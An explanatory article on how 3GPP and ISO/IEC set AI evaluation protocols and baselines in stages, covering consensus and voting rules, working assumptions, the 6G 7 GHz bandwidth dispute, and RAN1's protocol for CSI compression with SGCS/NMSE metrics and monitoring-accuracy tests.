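# How Standards Bodies Set AI Evaluation Protocols and Baselines in Stages

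## What is a staged standards process, and what does it fix about an AI evaluation?

A standards body is an organisation whose members agree on technical documents that others build or test to. Most work in stages. Members study a question, make provisional decisions, list what remains open, and only then write binding text. Standards bodies now apply this process to artificial intelligence, where members must agree on how to measure a system before they can agree on what to require of it. Most of the examples below come from 3GPP (the Third Generation Partnership Project), which specifies mobile networks, and from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish joint standards on information technology.

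Suppose two equipment makers each train a neural network to compress the report that a phone sends back about its radio channel. The first announces a gain of 20 per cent and the second a gain of 4 per cent. This gap need not mean that one network is better, because the companies tested them differently. The first simulated phones in a single dense city layout, scored how closely the decompressed report matched the original, and compared its network with an old compression method. The second simulated a mixture of city and suburban channels, measured the data rate that users got, and compared its network with the best conventional method it could find.

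The two companies lack a common evaluation protocol, meaning the agreed data, conditions, metrics and reporting rules for comparing systems. They also lack a common baseline, the reference against which a result is compared. The baseline alone can produce a gap of this size. If the old method delivers 100 megabits per second, the best conventional method 115 and a neural network 120, the network is 20 per cent better than the old method and about 4 per cent better than the best conventional one. A protocol that fixes the data and the metric but lets each company choose its baseline would still allow both claims.

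A generalisation test puts a model in conditions that differ from those it was trained on. If the company that tested on a single city layout also trained on that layout, it did not test generalisation, and its score would not show whether the network had merely learned the quirks of one set of streets. The rival's mixture of channels, though it looks more demanding, does not test generalisation either if the training data held the same mixture. A protocol therefore has to specify the training data as well as the test data.

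### The radio link in brief

The example has a real counterpart in 5G mobile networks, where phones and other devices (called UEs, for "user equipment", in 5G documents) connect through base stations (called gNBs). Buildings, movement and reflections distort the signal between the two. The device measures the distortion and sends back channel state information (CSI), which the base station uses to shape its transmissions. These reports take up radio capacity that could otherwise carry users' data.

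*Artificial Intelligence in 3GPP 5G-Advanced* (Lin, 2023) describes three uses of AI for the radio link that 3GPP picked as pilots, to compare each with methods that use no AI.

- **CSI feedback.** An encoder in the device compresses the report and a decoder in the base station restores it. This is a two-sided model, since half of it runs at each end. A separate variant runs only in the device and predicts future CSI from past measurements.
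- **Beam selection.** A base station can send its signal in many narrow beams and has to find the best one for each device. The AI model works from measurements of one set of beams and infers the best beam in another set, either now or at a later moment. The aim is to spend less time and signalling on the search.
- **Positioning.** A model estimates where the device is, which is hard when buildings block the direct path. It can output the location itself, or an intermediate quantity such as the signal's arrival time, which a conventional method then turns into a location.

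Private evaluation is especially awkward for two-sided models. The phone and the base station often come from different manufacturers, so one company's encoder score depends on a decoder that a competitor may have built.

### Who agrees, and what counts as agreement

3GPP (2026), in its *Working Procedures*, describes itself as a collaboration without legal personality among seven standards organisations: ARIB and TTC in Japan, CCSA in China, ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, TTA in Korea and TSDSI in India. Companies do the technical work. A company that belongs to one of the seven organisations can join 3GPP as an "Individual Member" if it agrees to contribute and, as far as feasible, to use the results. Large firms often hold several memberships through different subsidiaries and regions, and the rules cap any one corporate group at 16 votes in a ballot. Engineers work out the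 details in working groups such as RAN1, which handles the physical radio layer, and RAN4, which sets radio performance requirements. A Technical Specification Group above them gives final approval; its meetings are called plenaries.

In ISO and IEC, each country votes through a national body, which also appoints experts to the working groups. Under the ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026), those experts act in a personal capacity. An engineer from a chip maker may therefore write much of a draft, but her country's national body casts the vote on it.

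The procedure also matters in trade law, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, a page from the two bodies' joint committee on information technology, lists the principles that determine whether a standard counts as international, including transparency, openness, and impartiality and consensus.

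3GPP and ISO/IEC define consensus, in almost the same words, as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. Neither definition requires unanimity. ISO/IEC leaves it entirely to the committee's leadership to judge whether consensus exists. Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it at minuted meetings, and even then it is "not akin to a right to veto". The leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may record the objection and proceed, and the objectors may appeal.

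In 3GPP, the chair can call a vote when consensus fails, and a proposal passes with 71 per cent of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Opponents with 30 per cent of the votes can therefore block it. In the example, either of the two companies acting alone would probably have to accept a baseline it dislikes, while a sizeable bloc of firms could keep the question open.

### Two ladders

Both organisations move a text up a ladder on which less and less can change.

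| Step | In 3GPP | In ISO/IEC | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Study item, ending in a Technical Report | Preliminary work item (optional) | Everything, including whether to write a standard at all |
| Go-ahead | Work item, with at least four supporting members | New work item proposal, with a two-thirds vote and normally experts from at least four or five countries | The content; in ISO/IEC a wider scope needs a new two-thirds vote |
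| Drafting | Versions numbered from 0, then from 1 | Working draft, then committee draft | All technical content |
| Decision | Version 2, put to the plenary | Enquiry draft, with a 12-week vote | Technical details, but a changed text needs another decision |
| Last check | None | Final draft, with a six-week vote | Nothing technical |
| After adoption | Change requests; after a freeze, essentially corrections only | Revision or amendment, as a new project | What the members agree to reopen |

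ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the European partner's edition of a 3GPP manual, describes a study item as a feasibility study that results in a Technical Report. If the results are positive, one or more work items may follow to produce the specifications. Not every feature starts with a study. *How a radio feature travels from a question to a rule*, an independent guide built on 3GPP's document database, counts 3,230 pieces of work that the radio plenary had opened by August 2026, of which only 217 were studies, including one on AI for the radio link.

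While a study runs, the working group builds on provisional decisions, called working assumptions, and keeps a record of open items. The group adds to the report gradually. By the same guide's count, the radio groups had submitted 2,684 draft study reports and 23,061 proposed changes to them, or nearly nine changes per draft.

The first digit of a specification's version number shows how far it has progressed. A draft starts at 0. It moves to 1 when the responsible group considers it at least 60 per cent stable and presents it to the plenary for information, and to 2 when the group considers it 80 per cent stable and asks for approval. ETSI concedes that these percentages are "obviously subjective". After approval, the first digit becomes the release number. A release is a set of specifications complete enough to build a mobile system from. Releases come out roughly once a year, and a feature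 that misses the date normally waits for the next one.

The version history of 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2024) shows that a staged process can move at an uneven pace. (NR, or New Radio, is the 5G radio standard.) RAN1 led the study, and the report's editors came from Qualcomm, Ericsson and CAICT, a Chinese research institute. Version 0.0.0 appeared in June 2022 with a note that the group had not endorsed it, and almost a year passed before version 0.1.0. Version 1.0.0, considered "at least 60 per cent stable", followed in September 2023, and version 2.0.0 on 4 December. The approved text, version 18.0.0 for Release 18, appeared in January 2024, a little over four months after version 1.0.0.

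An approved text can still change, but only through a formal process. Any member can file a change request, and the plenary should accept or reject it whole. Once the plenary freezes a release, new functions go into the next one. The frozen texts can still receive essential corrections, which engineers call FASMO (for "frequent and serious misoperation"), and adjustments that keep the release consistent.

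ISO/IEC puts more formal voting between the draft and the published standard. National bodies do most of their arguing over the committee draft. They have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. It keeps revising the draft until the chair finds consensus or the committee abandons or defers the project. At the enquiry vote, two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. A national body that would accept the draft only if the text changed has to vote no, and a no vote counts only if it includes technical reasons. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise a revised text goes to another vote, and on the final draft national bodies can only vote yes, vote no or abstain. ISO/IEC files technical comments made at that point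 for the next review.

ISO/IEC cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the same method, does not count towards the limit. This exemption suits evaluation standards because a test method is of little use if two laboratories cannot get the same result from it.

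ISO/IEC has a shorter route for subjects still under development, which leads to a Technical Specification. The working draft can go directly to an eight-week ballot, and it is published if a two-thirds majority approves it. A committee may also use this route when it cannot settle the technical issues of a full standard in time. The name can be confusing, because a Technical Specification is an intermediate document in ISO/IEC but the final stage in 3GPP. However, ISO/IEC permits competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. In principle, the two companies could each cite a published document and go on reporting 20 per cent and 4 per cent.

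### "Shall", "should" and the limits of a report

In 3GPP, a Technical Specification contains normative provisions, which a product must satisfy to conform, whereas a Technical Report is mainly informative. The preamble to 3GPP's draft report *TR 21.802* (2025) explains that "shall" marks a mandatory requirement, that "should" marks a recommendation, and that "shall" does not appear in Technical Reports. ISO/IEC is stricter about its own Technical Reports, which may not contain recommendations or permissions.

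If a standard includes the sentence "The company shall test the model on at least one city layout absent from its training data," a company that skips this test cannot claim conformity. If "shall" were changed to "should," the company could skip the test and still claim conformity. Even "shall" binds only companies that want to make that claim. ISO/IEC (2021) notes in the drafting rules of its *Directives, Part 2* that a document imposes no obligation by itself, although a law or contract that refers to it can.

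An evaluation protocol in a study report, such as the one RAN1 produced for AI, is not binding. But a company that wants other members to believe its figures has good reason to use the agreed conditions, and the other members can see immediately when it hasn't used them.

Turning such a protocol into requirements takes more than changing its verbs, because ISO/IEC admits only requirements that can be verified objectively. It bans phrases like "sufficiently strong", so a standard could not include "the model shall be robust" without also giving a test and a threshold. A standard also may not specify a product's reliability unless a known method can check the claim in a reasonably short time.

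Under the same rules, a standard should preferably specify performance rather than design. A standard for tables, for example, should state what load and tilt a table must withstand, not require four wooden legs. An AI standard would likewise state what a model must achieve under given conditions and leave its architecture to the manufacturer. The standard then depends almost entirely on its test conditions, and ISO/IEC warns that specifying by performance can make testing complicated, costly and long.

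## How does a provisional decision become a settled one?

Members can rarely settle every condition of a test in one meeting. A baseline may depend on a channel model that another group has not finished, or two firms may distrust each other's figures. If every point had to wait for full consensus, nobody could start simulating. 3GPP's working groups therefore rely on provisional decisions. They have developed rules, partly written and partly customary, for how a member can overturn one.

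### Working assumptions

After discussions in several working groups, the chairs of 3GPP's radio groups proposed definitions of "agreement" and "working assumption" to their plenary in *Definition and methodology in TSG RAN Working Groups* (1999). Under the proposal, a specification or part of one is agreed once the group reaches consensus on it. A working assumption is a basis for the specification that some delegates cannot accept as an agreement, but that the group has consensus to put in the text. A company can therefore think a value is wrong and still consent to its appearing in the draft, so that others have something to work from.

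The chairs proposed letting the plenary approve a specification that contains working assumptions, with the approval covering only the agreed parts. They recommended labelling the assumptions clearly or moving them to an annex. Otherwise, a reader outside the group cannot tell which sentences of an approved document the members agreed on.

When someone wants to challenge a working assumption, the chair sets a date, normally the next meeting, by which opponents must submit written contributions. If none arrive, the assumption counts as agreed. If opponents submit contributions and the group cannot resolve the matter, the chairs recommended taking it to the plenary.

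Suppose the group in the earlier example adopts the old compression method as its baseline, under a working assumption. The rival company objects that this baseline makes neural networks look better than they are. It has until the next meeting to submit a written case, probably with simulations. If its engineers are too busy with other topics to prepare one, the baseline becomes agreed, although nobody has shown that it is a good one.

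An agreement becomes harder to reopen over time. Until the completion date for the subject, a challenger can raise it again in the ordinary way. Once the group misses that date or the plenary approves the specification, the challenger has to supply a complete counter-proposal, including the changes it would require in other specifications. The group gives the counter-proposal lower priority unless it corrects an error or makes an essential improvement. Objecting is therefore easiest early on, when members have the least evidence about whether a choice was sound.

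The *Working Procedures* that 3GPP has applied since 13 January 2026 define consensus but not "working assumption", so the use of that term now depends largely on custom. The idea that silence means consent is still written down. School of Specs' *How a 3GPP meeting decides, and the word it decides in*, a chapter of an online guide, describes a model procedure for email decisions from 3GPP's manual on working methods. Members have two weeks to comment, and if nobody does, agreement is automatic. In meeting reports, "agreed" normally marks a working group's decision that the plenary still has to confirm, while "approved" means that the decision is final.

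### Working agreements

In 2009, 3GPP added a procedure called a working agreement to its rules for cases where a clear majority favours one approach and a small minority keeps objecting. The chair declares the working agreement and records it in the meeting report. The majority can then carry on with its approach while 3GPP posts the decision on a public web page and waits for challenges.

Any member organisation can challenge a working agreement and force a vote by telling the chair of the group that will hold it. Any vote takes place at the next meeting of the working group or its parent plenary, whichever comes first, excluding meetings less than 14 days away. Challenges close seven days before that meeting. If there are none by then, the issue is closed. Otherwise, the agreement goes to a vote under the usual 71 per cent rule, but without the usual quorum. If the vote falls short, the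 group must reverse every change it made based on the agreement and resume seeking consensus.

One member can trigger a vote but needs allies to win it. In November 2019 the chair of SA6, a working group on applications, declared a working agreement that 12 companies supported and two opposed. Nobody challenged it, and on that split it would have won 86 per cent of a vote. But support in a meeting does not always predict the result of a vote. In March 2019 the radio plenary approved three changes concerning channel measurements over the sustained objection of two companies, and members later voted to overturn them.

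Both cases appear in 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements*, a register with entries from 2011 to August 2024. It lists 59 separate decisions, if one duplicated entry counts once:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged in time | 37 |
| Opponents withdrew | 7 |
| Members found a compromise | 7 |
| A vote overturned the working agreement | 5 |
| A vote confirmed it | 3 |

Working agreements lost five of the eight votes, but chairs may still usually judge the majority correctly, since a challenger who expects to lose has good reason to withdraw or settle beforehand. More importantly, over 60 per cent of these contested decisions became final because nobody acted before the deadline.

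None of the 59 came from RAN1, so no member used this procedure to force a vote on the evaluation protocol in its AI study. RAN4 used the procedure more often. In 2011 and 2014, it recorded disputed changes as agreed by "working assumption" even though it put them through the procedure for working agreements.

### How drafts record an open item

Many questions never reach either stage in the meeting where members first discuss them. Delegates then record the disagreement in the draft, using a small stock of phrases and symbols. Two RAN4 documents on 6G, 3GPP's *WF on [118][101-A] 6GR system parameter (part I)* (2026) and 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [119][101-A] 6G system parameter (part I)* (2026), contain several of them. ("WF" stands for "way forward", a proposed next step.)

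| Marker | Example | What it lets a participant do |
|---|---|---|
| FFS, "for further study" | Frequency spacing in a band near 15 GHz: "FFS (30, 60, or 120 kHz)" | Argue for any of the answers, but not present one as the group's choice |
| Square brackets | Transmit power class for a simulation: "PC3/[PC2]" | Work with the bracketed value for now, or ask to change or delete it without reopening an agreement |
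| Numbered options, no agreement | Smallest channel width near 7 GHz: proposals from 20 to 200 MHz | Keep defending a preferred option and bring evidence for it |
| "Not precluded" | A 6G solution to a problem that 5G left without a standard one | Bring an alternative later, though nobody else has to study it |
| "Companies to report" | Whether a simulation used a particular method of limiting signal peaks | Choose a setting privately, provided the results disclose it |

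Recording unresolved questions is routine enough that 3GPP (2026) gives RAN4 delegates a template for it. The template already contains the line "Open issue needs further discussion", followed by spaces for Option 1 and Option 2.

The marker that matters most for evaluation is the one that lets companies choose and report. In May 2026, RAN4 was comparing signal designs that might let a phone transmit at higher power. The results depend on how each company models the phone's power amplifier. According to the topic summary, companies had found gains of up to 3 decibels, which is a doubling of power, but switching between types of amplifier model could change a result by as much.

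The summary's editor, a delegate from Huawei, noted that some companies had not used the agreed assumptions and that the uncalibrated results were "very hard to compare". The editor recommended calibrating everyone's models on a common baseline signal before any further comparison and collecting results in a single format. Under these recommendations, companies could still choose between two families of amplifier model if they stated which one they used. Readers would then at least be able to see why two figures differ, though not what either company would have found with the other's model.

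### The 7 GHz dispute

In February and March 2026, members contested a working agreement on the width of the radio channel that a 6G device uses in the band around 7 GHz. A wider channel carries more data at once but needs more complex hardware that draws more power. Many other design choices depend on this width.

RAN4 had started on the question before RAN1 was ready. At a meeting in October 2025, 3GPP delegates agreed that RAN4 could make preliminary assessments "in the absence of RAN1 agreements". When RAN4 met in Gothenburg from 9 to 13 February, many companies, especially device makers, wanted a maximum of 200 MHz in both directions. Others wanted 400 MHz, perhaps only for transmissions to the device or only for expensive phones. Some proposed reaching 400 MHz by combining two 200 MHz channels. According to 3GPP's draft way forward from that meeting, the chair asked members to clarify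 what was feasible first, and then compare one wide channel with two narrow ones on efficiency, switching delay, power consumption and complexity.

The fullest public account of what followed is *The 7 GHz Bandwidth Deal* (2026) by Ofinno, a wireless technology company that submits its own proposals to 3GPP. The RAN4 chair declared a working agreement, numbered R4-2602322. For transmissions to the device, the group found a single 400 MHz channel feasible and preferable on the network side. It also found 400 MHz technically achievable in the device, but most makers of device chips preferred 200 MHz. Members still had not agreed whether one wide channel differed meaningfully from two narrow ones, the comparison the chair had asked for. For transmissions from the device, the group took 200 MHz as the starting point on the device side, because most device vendors considered 400 MHz infeasible.

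At least one member challenged the working agreement. The next eligible meeting was the radio plenary in Fukuoka, which opened on 9 March, so the rules required challenges by 2 March. After long debate, the plenary approved a compromise, RP-260798, and cancelled the vote.

Under the compromise, as Ofinno describes it, the 6G specifications will support 200 MHz, 400 MHz and values in between for transmissions to the device. Devices do not have to support 400 MHz. Those that do can use either one set of radio components or two working together, but the choice must make no difference to the rest of the system. For transmissions from the device, the working groups will study a maximum of 200 MHz. The plenary postponed the question of 400 MHz in that direction until after Release 20.

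Other sources confirm the main figures. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026), an April webinar, gave maximum device bandwidths of 400 MHz for downlink and 200 MHz for uplink. Wanshi Chen had chaired the radio plenary until 2025. RCR Wireless (2026) reported the same outcome in July and added that the network side would support up to 400 MHz in both directions.

The threat of a vote gave members a deadline, and they met it by agreeing on a text that each camp could accept. Device makers can leave out the wide channel, while its supporters know that the specifications will include it. Much of the technical argument then returned to RAN4. 3GPP's topic summary for the Dalian meeting shows that by May, members were discussing whether a device with two sets of components needs a gap between the two halves of the channel. They also had three options for setting the boundary: the network could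 indicate it, the specification could fix it, or the device could handle it invisibly. The summary proposed no gap as the baseline and marked the details of the boundary "for further study" (FFS).

### Data collection on the device

An open item can also leave a release without a technical answer. An AI model that runs in a phone needs training data from phones, and 3GPP considered whether to standardise how devices deliver it. The issues include who controls the transfer, how much data the network operator can see, and how to protect users' privacy. RAN2, the radio protocol group, was already comparing solutions on these points in a two-week email discussion in spring 2024, which MediaTek summarised in 3GPP's *Report of [POST125bis][020][AI/ML PHY] UE side data collection* (2024).

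In December 2025 the radio plenary decided that Release 20 would contain no binding work on the subject. 3GPP's *Draft Agenda* (2026), which the RAN1 chair prepared for the February meeting, reproduces the decision (RP-253847). The plenary moved the work to 6G to avoid parallel work in 5G and 6G, but it encouraged the groups responsible for architecture, management and security to finish their studies so that 6G could use the lessons. Members also recorded that the lack of a binding phase in 5G "does not preclude standardized solutions in 6G".

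That last sentence keeps opponents of a standard from later citing the 5G decision as a precedent. But the plenary did not choose between the solutions RAN2 had been comparing or commit 6G to adopting one. RAN3, which handles network interfaces, had begun drafting general principles for 6G data collection in November, according to 3GPP's *Summary of Offline Discussion on 6G_DataCollection*. Its discussion focused on the radio network's role in producing, using and storing data.

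The move considerably delays any common method. Under the timetable that the plenary chairs proposed in March 2026, the first 6G specifications would freeze in March 2029, 21 months after the 5G part of Release 20. AI features do not have to wait that long, since Release 19 already covers beam prediction, positioning and CSI prediction with models that run at one end of the link, according to Jain and Chen. Until a common method exists, manufacturers that put such models in phones will presumably gather training data in their own ways. Companies could then test their models under identical conditions and still be unable to tell whether one did better because of its design or its training data.

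### Silence and surplus options

Provisional decisions keep work moving. RAN4 could examine wide channels months before RAN1 settled anything, and under a working agreement the majority need not stop for a challenge. If the challenge succeeds, the rules provide for restoring the earlier text, but engineers cannot recover the months they spent on simulations based on the provisional version. A company with many results on a provisional baseline will want to keep that baseline, whatever its initial view.

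Consent by silence is harder to defend, because a member that stays quiet may agree, may have given up, or may have nobody free to write the paper. At face-to-face meetings, 3GPP allows only delegates who are physically present to object or vote, which favours companies that can afford to send several people. The workload is also heavy. RAN4's topic summary for the May 2026 meeting lists nearly 70 company papers on channel bandwidth and related settings alone.

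3GPP also discourages objections directly. Every group's agenda must now include a reminder that members should sustain an objection only "as a very last resort", and where it is necessary and well justified. Jain and Chen present this guidance under the heading "No 'Easy' Objections". It makes sense against a firm that obstructs for commercial advantage, but it also discourages an engineer who suspects that a test setting is unrepresentative. The engineer may not be able to justify that suspicion until someone has run the test.

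A decision settled this way may reflect little more than the fact that members stopped arguing. In 2014 a group working on older mobile networks declared a working agreement on a set of disputed figures. According to 3GPP, the group averaged all the companies' proposals, then averaged the result with the second least stringent proposal. Nobody challenged this before the deadline, so it stood. The formula may have been a fair compromise, but it gives no independent reason to think the figures were technically right.

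Members can also avoid creating a losing side by keeping every side's option in the standard. The radio plenary tried to limit this for 6G by endorsing "lean and streamlined" standards with as few options as possible for the same function. A year later it approved a bandwidth compromise with two principal channel widths, further widths between them and two ways of building the device. It limited the resulting complexity by requiring both hardware designs to look the same to the rest of the system. A commentator in 6GWorld's *6G in Dalian*, writing about a separate dispute over network architecture, wondered whether the principle would constrain members or whether they would cite it while voting to add complexity of their own.

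The list of uses for AI is especially long. In April 2026, Jain and Chen wrote that the working groups had identified "(way too) many" uses of AI in the 6G radio network, and that it was unclear how to cut them to a reasonable number. A month earlier, according to Ofinno, the Fukuoka plenary had given each category of uses a lead group and arranged to review the assignments in September. This reduced the risk of duplicated work but did not shorten the list.

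Surplus options in an evaluation protocol multiply the number of ways to run the test. If three settings are left open and each permits two values, there are eight combinations, so two companies can both follow the protocol and never run the same test.

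## How did 3GPP write a shared protocol for evaluating AI on the radio link?

When RAN1 studied AI for 5G, more than two dozen sources (3GPP's term for the company or companies behind a submission) sent in results on CSI compression alone, using their own simulations and neural networks. To make those results comparable, RAN1 wrote an evaluation protocol into TR 38.843, the Release 18 study report.

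3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023) contains version 1.2.0, a nearly final draft with additions from RAN2. 3GPP uploaded it four days before the version it submitted to the plenary for approval, so some details may have changed. *Session notes for 8.1 Maintenance on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* records that RAN1 endorsed further changes in 2025. The core of the protocol has lasted, however. *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025) describes a later study in which RAN4 reused most of the simulation settings. 3GPP documents show that a RAN1 moderator proposed the same accuracy scores for new CSI evaluations in February 2026.

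### The mandate

The study's mandate required RAN1 to compare AI methods with "a state-of-the-art baseline" on performance, delay and computational complexity. RAN1 also had to consider signalling overhead, power consumption, memory, hardware and the ability to generalise. It had to look at common assumptions for the data companies would use for training a model, choosing between versions of it and testing the result.

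The mandate left the group to decide, among other things, whether to supplement simulations with field measurements and whether companies should calibrate their simulations with an agreed base model. RAN1 was not expected to specify the AI models themselves. Companies would keep control of their designs but had to describe their models and training methods so that others could cross-check the results.

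The order of work also shaped the protocol. RAN2 could start only after RAN1 had made enough progress, and RAN4, which would work out how to test devices, had to wait for both. RAN1 therefore designed its protocol to compare methods in a study, before anyone had decided how to test a product. The scope clause containing this mandate was still in square brackets in the November 2023 draft, near the end of the study.

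### The simulated network

3GPP's own statistical channel models are the default source of data. A simulator draws the strength, delay and angle of each signal path at random from distributions that represent a type of place, such as a dense city or an indoor hotspot. Two companies that use the same model will get different individual channels, but the statistics should be similar.

For CSI feedback, RAN1 made system-level simulation the default. This kind of simulation covers many cells, with devices that interfere with one another and compete for capacity. Companies could also simulate a single link between one device and one base station. 3GPP's main defaults for the system-level simulations were:

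| Setting | Default | Room for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Dense city, large cells, base stations 200 m apart | Other scenarios allowed |
| Carrier frequency | 2 GHz | 4 GHz optional |
| Base station antennas | 32 or 16 ports | Companies report which; others allowed |
| Devices, for compression | 80% indoors at 3 km/h, 20% outdoors at 30 km/h | None listed |
| Devices, for prediction | All outdoors, at 10 to 120 km/h | Several speeds |
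| Traffic | Packets of 0.5 megabytes, network 20, 50 or 70% loaded | Other traffic models allowed |
| Timing | A CSI report every 5 ms, applied 4 ms later | None listed |
| Channel measurement | Realistic, with errors | Companies choose how to model the errors |

The last row matters because a phone never measures its channel perfectly. Companies could assume perfect measurement when calibrating or comparing intermediate results, but RAN1 wanted the study's conclusions to be based on realistic measurement. A company that simulated measurement errors still had to score the reconstructed CSI against the true channel. It had to do this for both the AI and the conventional method, so neither had an easier target.

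### Two scores for a reconstructed channel

In a typical compression test, the simulated device measures its channel and converts it into vectors that describe how the base station should combine its antennas. 3GPP allowed two measures of how closely the decoder's output matches these vectors: squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS) and normalised mean squared error (NMSE). For a true vector **h** and a reconstruction **ĥ**, the formulas are:

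$$\mathrm{SGCS}=\frac{|\mathbf{h}^{H}\hat{\mathbf{h}}|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2\,\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}
\qquad
\mathrm{NMSE}=\frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}$$

Actual channels are described with complex numbers, and the *H* marks the operation that lets two complex vectors be multiplied. With ordinary numbers, the top of the SGCS formula is computed by multiplying matching entries, adding the products and squaring the sum. ‖**h**‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

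If the true vector is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and 24² is 576. Each vector's squared entries sum to 25, so SGCS is 576 / (25 × 25), or about 0.92. The errors are 1 and −1, and their squares sum to 2, so NMSE is 2 / 25 = 0.08. Engineers usually convert NMSE to decibels, which gives about −11 dB here.

If the decoder returns (6, 8), exactly twice the true vector, SGCS is 50² / (25 × 100) = 1, a perfect score. But NMSE is (9 + 16) / 25 = 1, or 0 dB, no better than returning (0, 0). *CFM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models of radio channels, explains that SGCS measures agreement in direction, while NMSE measures how accurately a model reconstructs the whole vector. Direction matters most for aiming a beam, because doubling every entry leaves the relative settings of the antennas unchanged.

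The two scores also weight samples differently. SGCS weights every sample equally, while the NMSE formula in *CFM-Bench* divides total error by total channel energy, so samples with strong channels count for more. A company that instead averaged each sample's error-to-energy ratio would get a different NMSE from the same outputs.

RAN1 recommended SGCS for calibrating results and let companies add NMSE. When a device receives several parallel data streams, called layers, companies calculate SGCS for each layer separately.

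Both are intermediate metrics, since users care about data rates. The main metrics in the system-level simulations are throughput and the number of bits used for feedback. In 3GPP's results for small reports and a single layer, 14 sources found that AI improved SGCS by 2.6 to 8.8 per cent over the conventional method. Six sources found that it improved average throughput by only 0.29 to 2 per cent in a lightly loaded network, while nine found gains of 0.38 to 9 per cent in a heavily loaded one. A company that published only its SGCS gain could therefore overstate the benefit to users.

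The other uses of AI need different metrics. For beam selection, *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists prediction accuracy and the reduction in measurement signals. For positioning, the main metric is the horizontal error that 90 per cent of estimates stay within. The simulated data must also include problems specific to the task, such as imperfectly synchronised base station clocks.

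### Counting the costs

A larger neural network may score better simply because it does more work. RAN1's common metrics therefore include costs as well as performance:

- **Signalling overhead** covers the radio capacity needed to collect data, deliver models and send other messages that the AI requires.
- **Inference complexity** is the work of running the model, including any processing before and after it. Companies report the number of operations and the number of parameters.
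- **Training complexity** is the work of producing the model.
- **Model-management cost** covers the storage and computation needed to monitor, update or switch models, or to fall back to a conventional method.

RAN1 asked companies to count real-valued operations and parameters, whatever arithmetic the model used internally, so that they would all use the same units. The draft uses "shall" here, although it is a Technical Report. For compression, companies report the encoder and decoder separately. If a single network handles every layer in turn, they count its operations once per layer but its memory only once.

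3GPP acknowledged that operation counts may not reflect the real burden, which also depends on the hardware and how well the software is optimised. Still, the counts varied widely, from 10 million to 800 million operations for most encoders in the study and from 10 million to 1.1 billion for most decoders. A 5 per cent gain from one company could therefore come from an encoder that needs 80 times as many operations as a rival's.

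RAN1 set no common limit on complexity for these comparisons, and companies did not measure every item on the list. When they compared ways of monitoring a compression model, for example, they did not evaluate the methods' complexity or the overhead of managing the extra model that some methods required.

### Testing the monitor

A model that performs well in a company's tests can perform badly when a phone enters unfamiliar surroundings. Networks need to detect this and switch back to a conventional method. Lin (2023), in *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence*, calls such monitoring "a must" for keeping AI features at least as good as the methods they replace.

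Monitoring CSI compression is awkward because the network has only the decoder's output. To calculate SGCS, it also needs the original CSI, which the device measured. The device can send a more detailed copy, but that uses radio capacity and still loses some precision. Alternatively, the device can run a stand-in for the network's decoder and estimate the score itself. Either way, the monitor gets an approximate score. RAN1 devised a three-step test of how good the approximation is:

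1. Generate a test set of *K* samples.
2. For each sample, subtract the ideal score from the measured score. The measured score is what the monitor would obtain in service. The ideal score uses the decoder's actual output and full-precision CSI, which is available in a simulation but may not be in a real network.
3. Calculate monitoring accuracy, the percentage of samples in which the gap, ignoring its sign, is below a threshold. RAN1 chose thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1.

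Here is the calculation for five invented samples:

| Invented sample | Ideal SGCS | Measured SGCS | Gap | Below 0.02? | Below 0.05? | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.04 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.68 | +0.08 | No | No | Yes |
| E | 0.92 | 0.80 | −0.12 | No | No | No |
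| **Accuracy** | | | | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

These percentages measure the monitor's accuracy, not the compression model's performance. If the model scored 0.30 on every sample and the monitor measured 0.30 each time, monitoring accuracy would be 100 per cent.

Averaging can hide individual errors. The mean ideal score in the table is 0.81 and the mean measured score is 0.794, a gap of 0.016. A network that averaged all five samples would meet the strictest threshold, even though three of the five individual measurements miss it. Two sources in the study also found that averaging over samples improved accuracy.

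RAN1 also allowed an optional version in which the monitor only has to judge whether the model scores above or below an acceptable limit. If the limit is 0.65, the monitor misjudges only sample D, measuring 0.68 when the ideal score is 0.60, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. With a limit of 0.70, it would classify all five samples correctly. This version is closer to the decision a network has to make, but the result depends heavily on the limit, which RAN1 left companies to choose.

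3GPP reported these ranges for the version with the three thresholds:

| How the monitor gets its score | Sources | Below 0.02 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device sends CSI in an existing format, setting 6 | 4 | 13.2–71.6% | 28.5–100% | 68.4–100% |
| Same format, setting 8 | 5 | 21–43% | 48.1–79.1% | 79.8–97.1% |
| Finer version, about 1,000 bits | 4 | 34.9–89% | 82.9–100% | 99.9–100% |
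| Finer version, about 1,600 bits | 2 | 89.1–97% | 99.9–100% | 100% |
| Device runs a stand-in decoder | 5 | 31–84% | 65.6–99.8% | 95–100% |

More detailed copies generally improve monitoring but take up more capacity. In RAN4's later study, the compressed report was only 64 bits long, so a 1,000-bit copy would take up about as much capacity as 16 reports.

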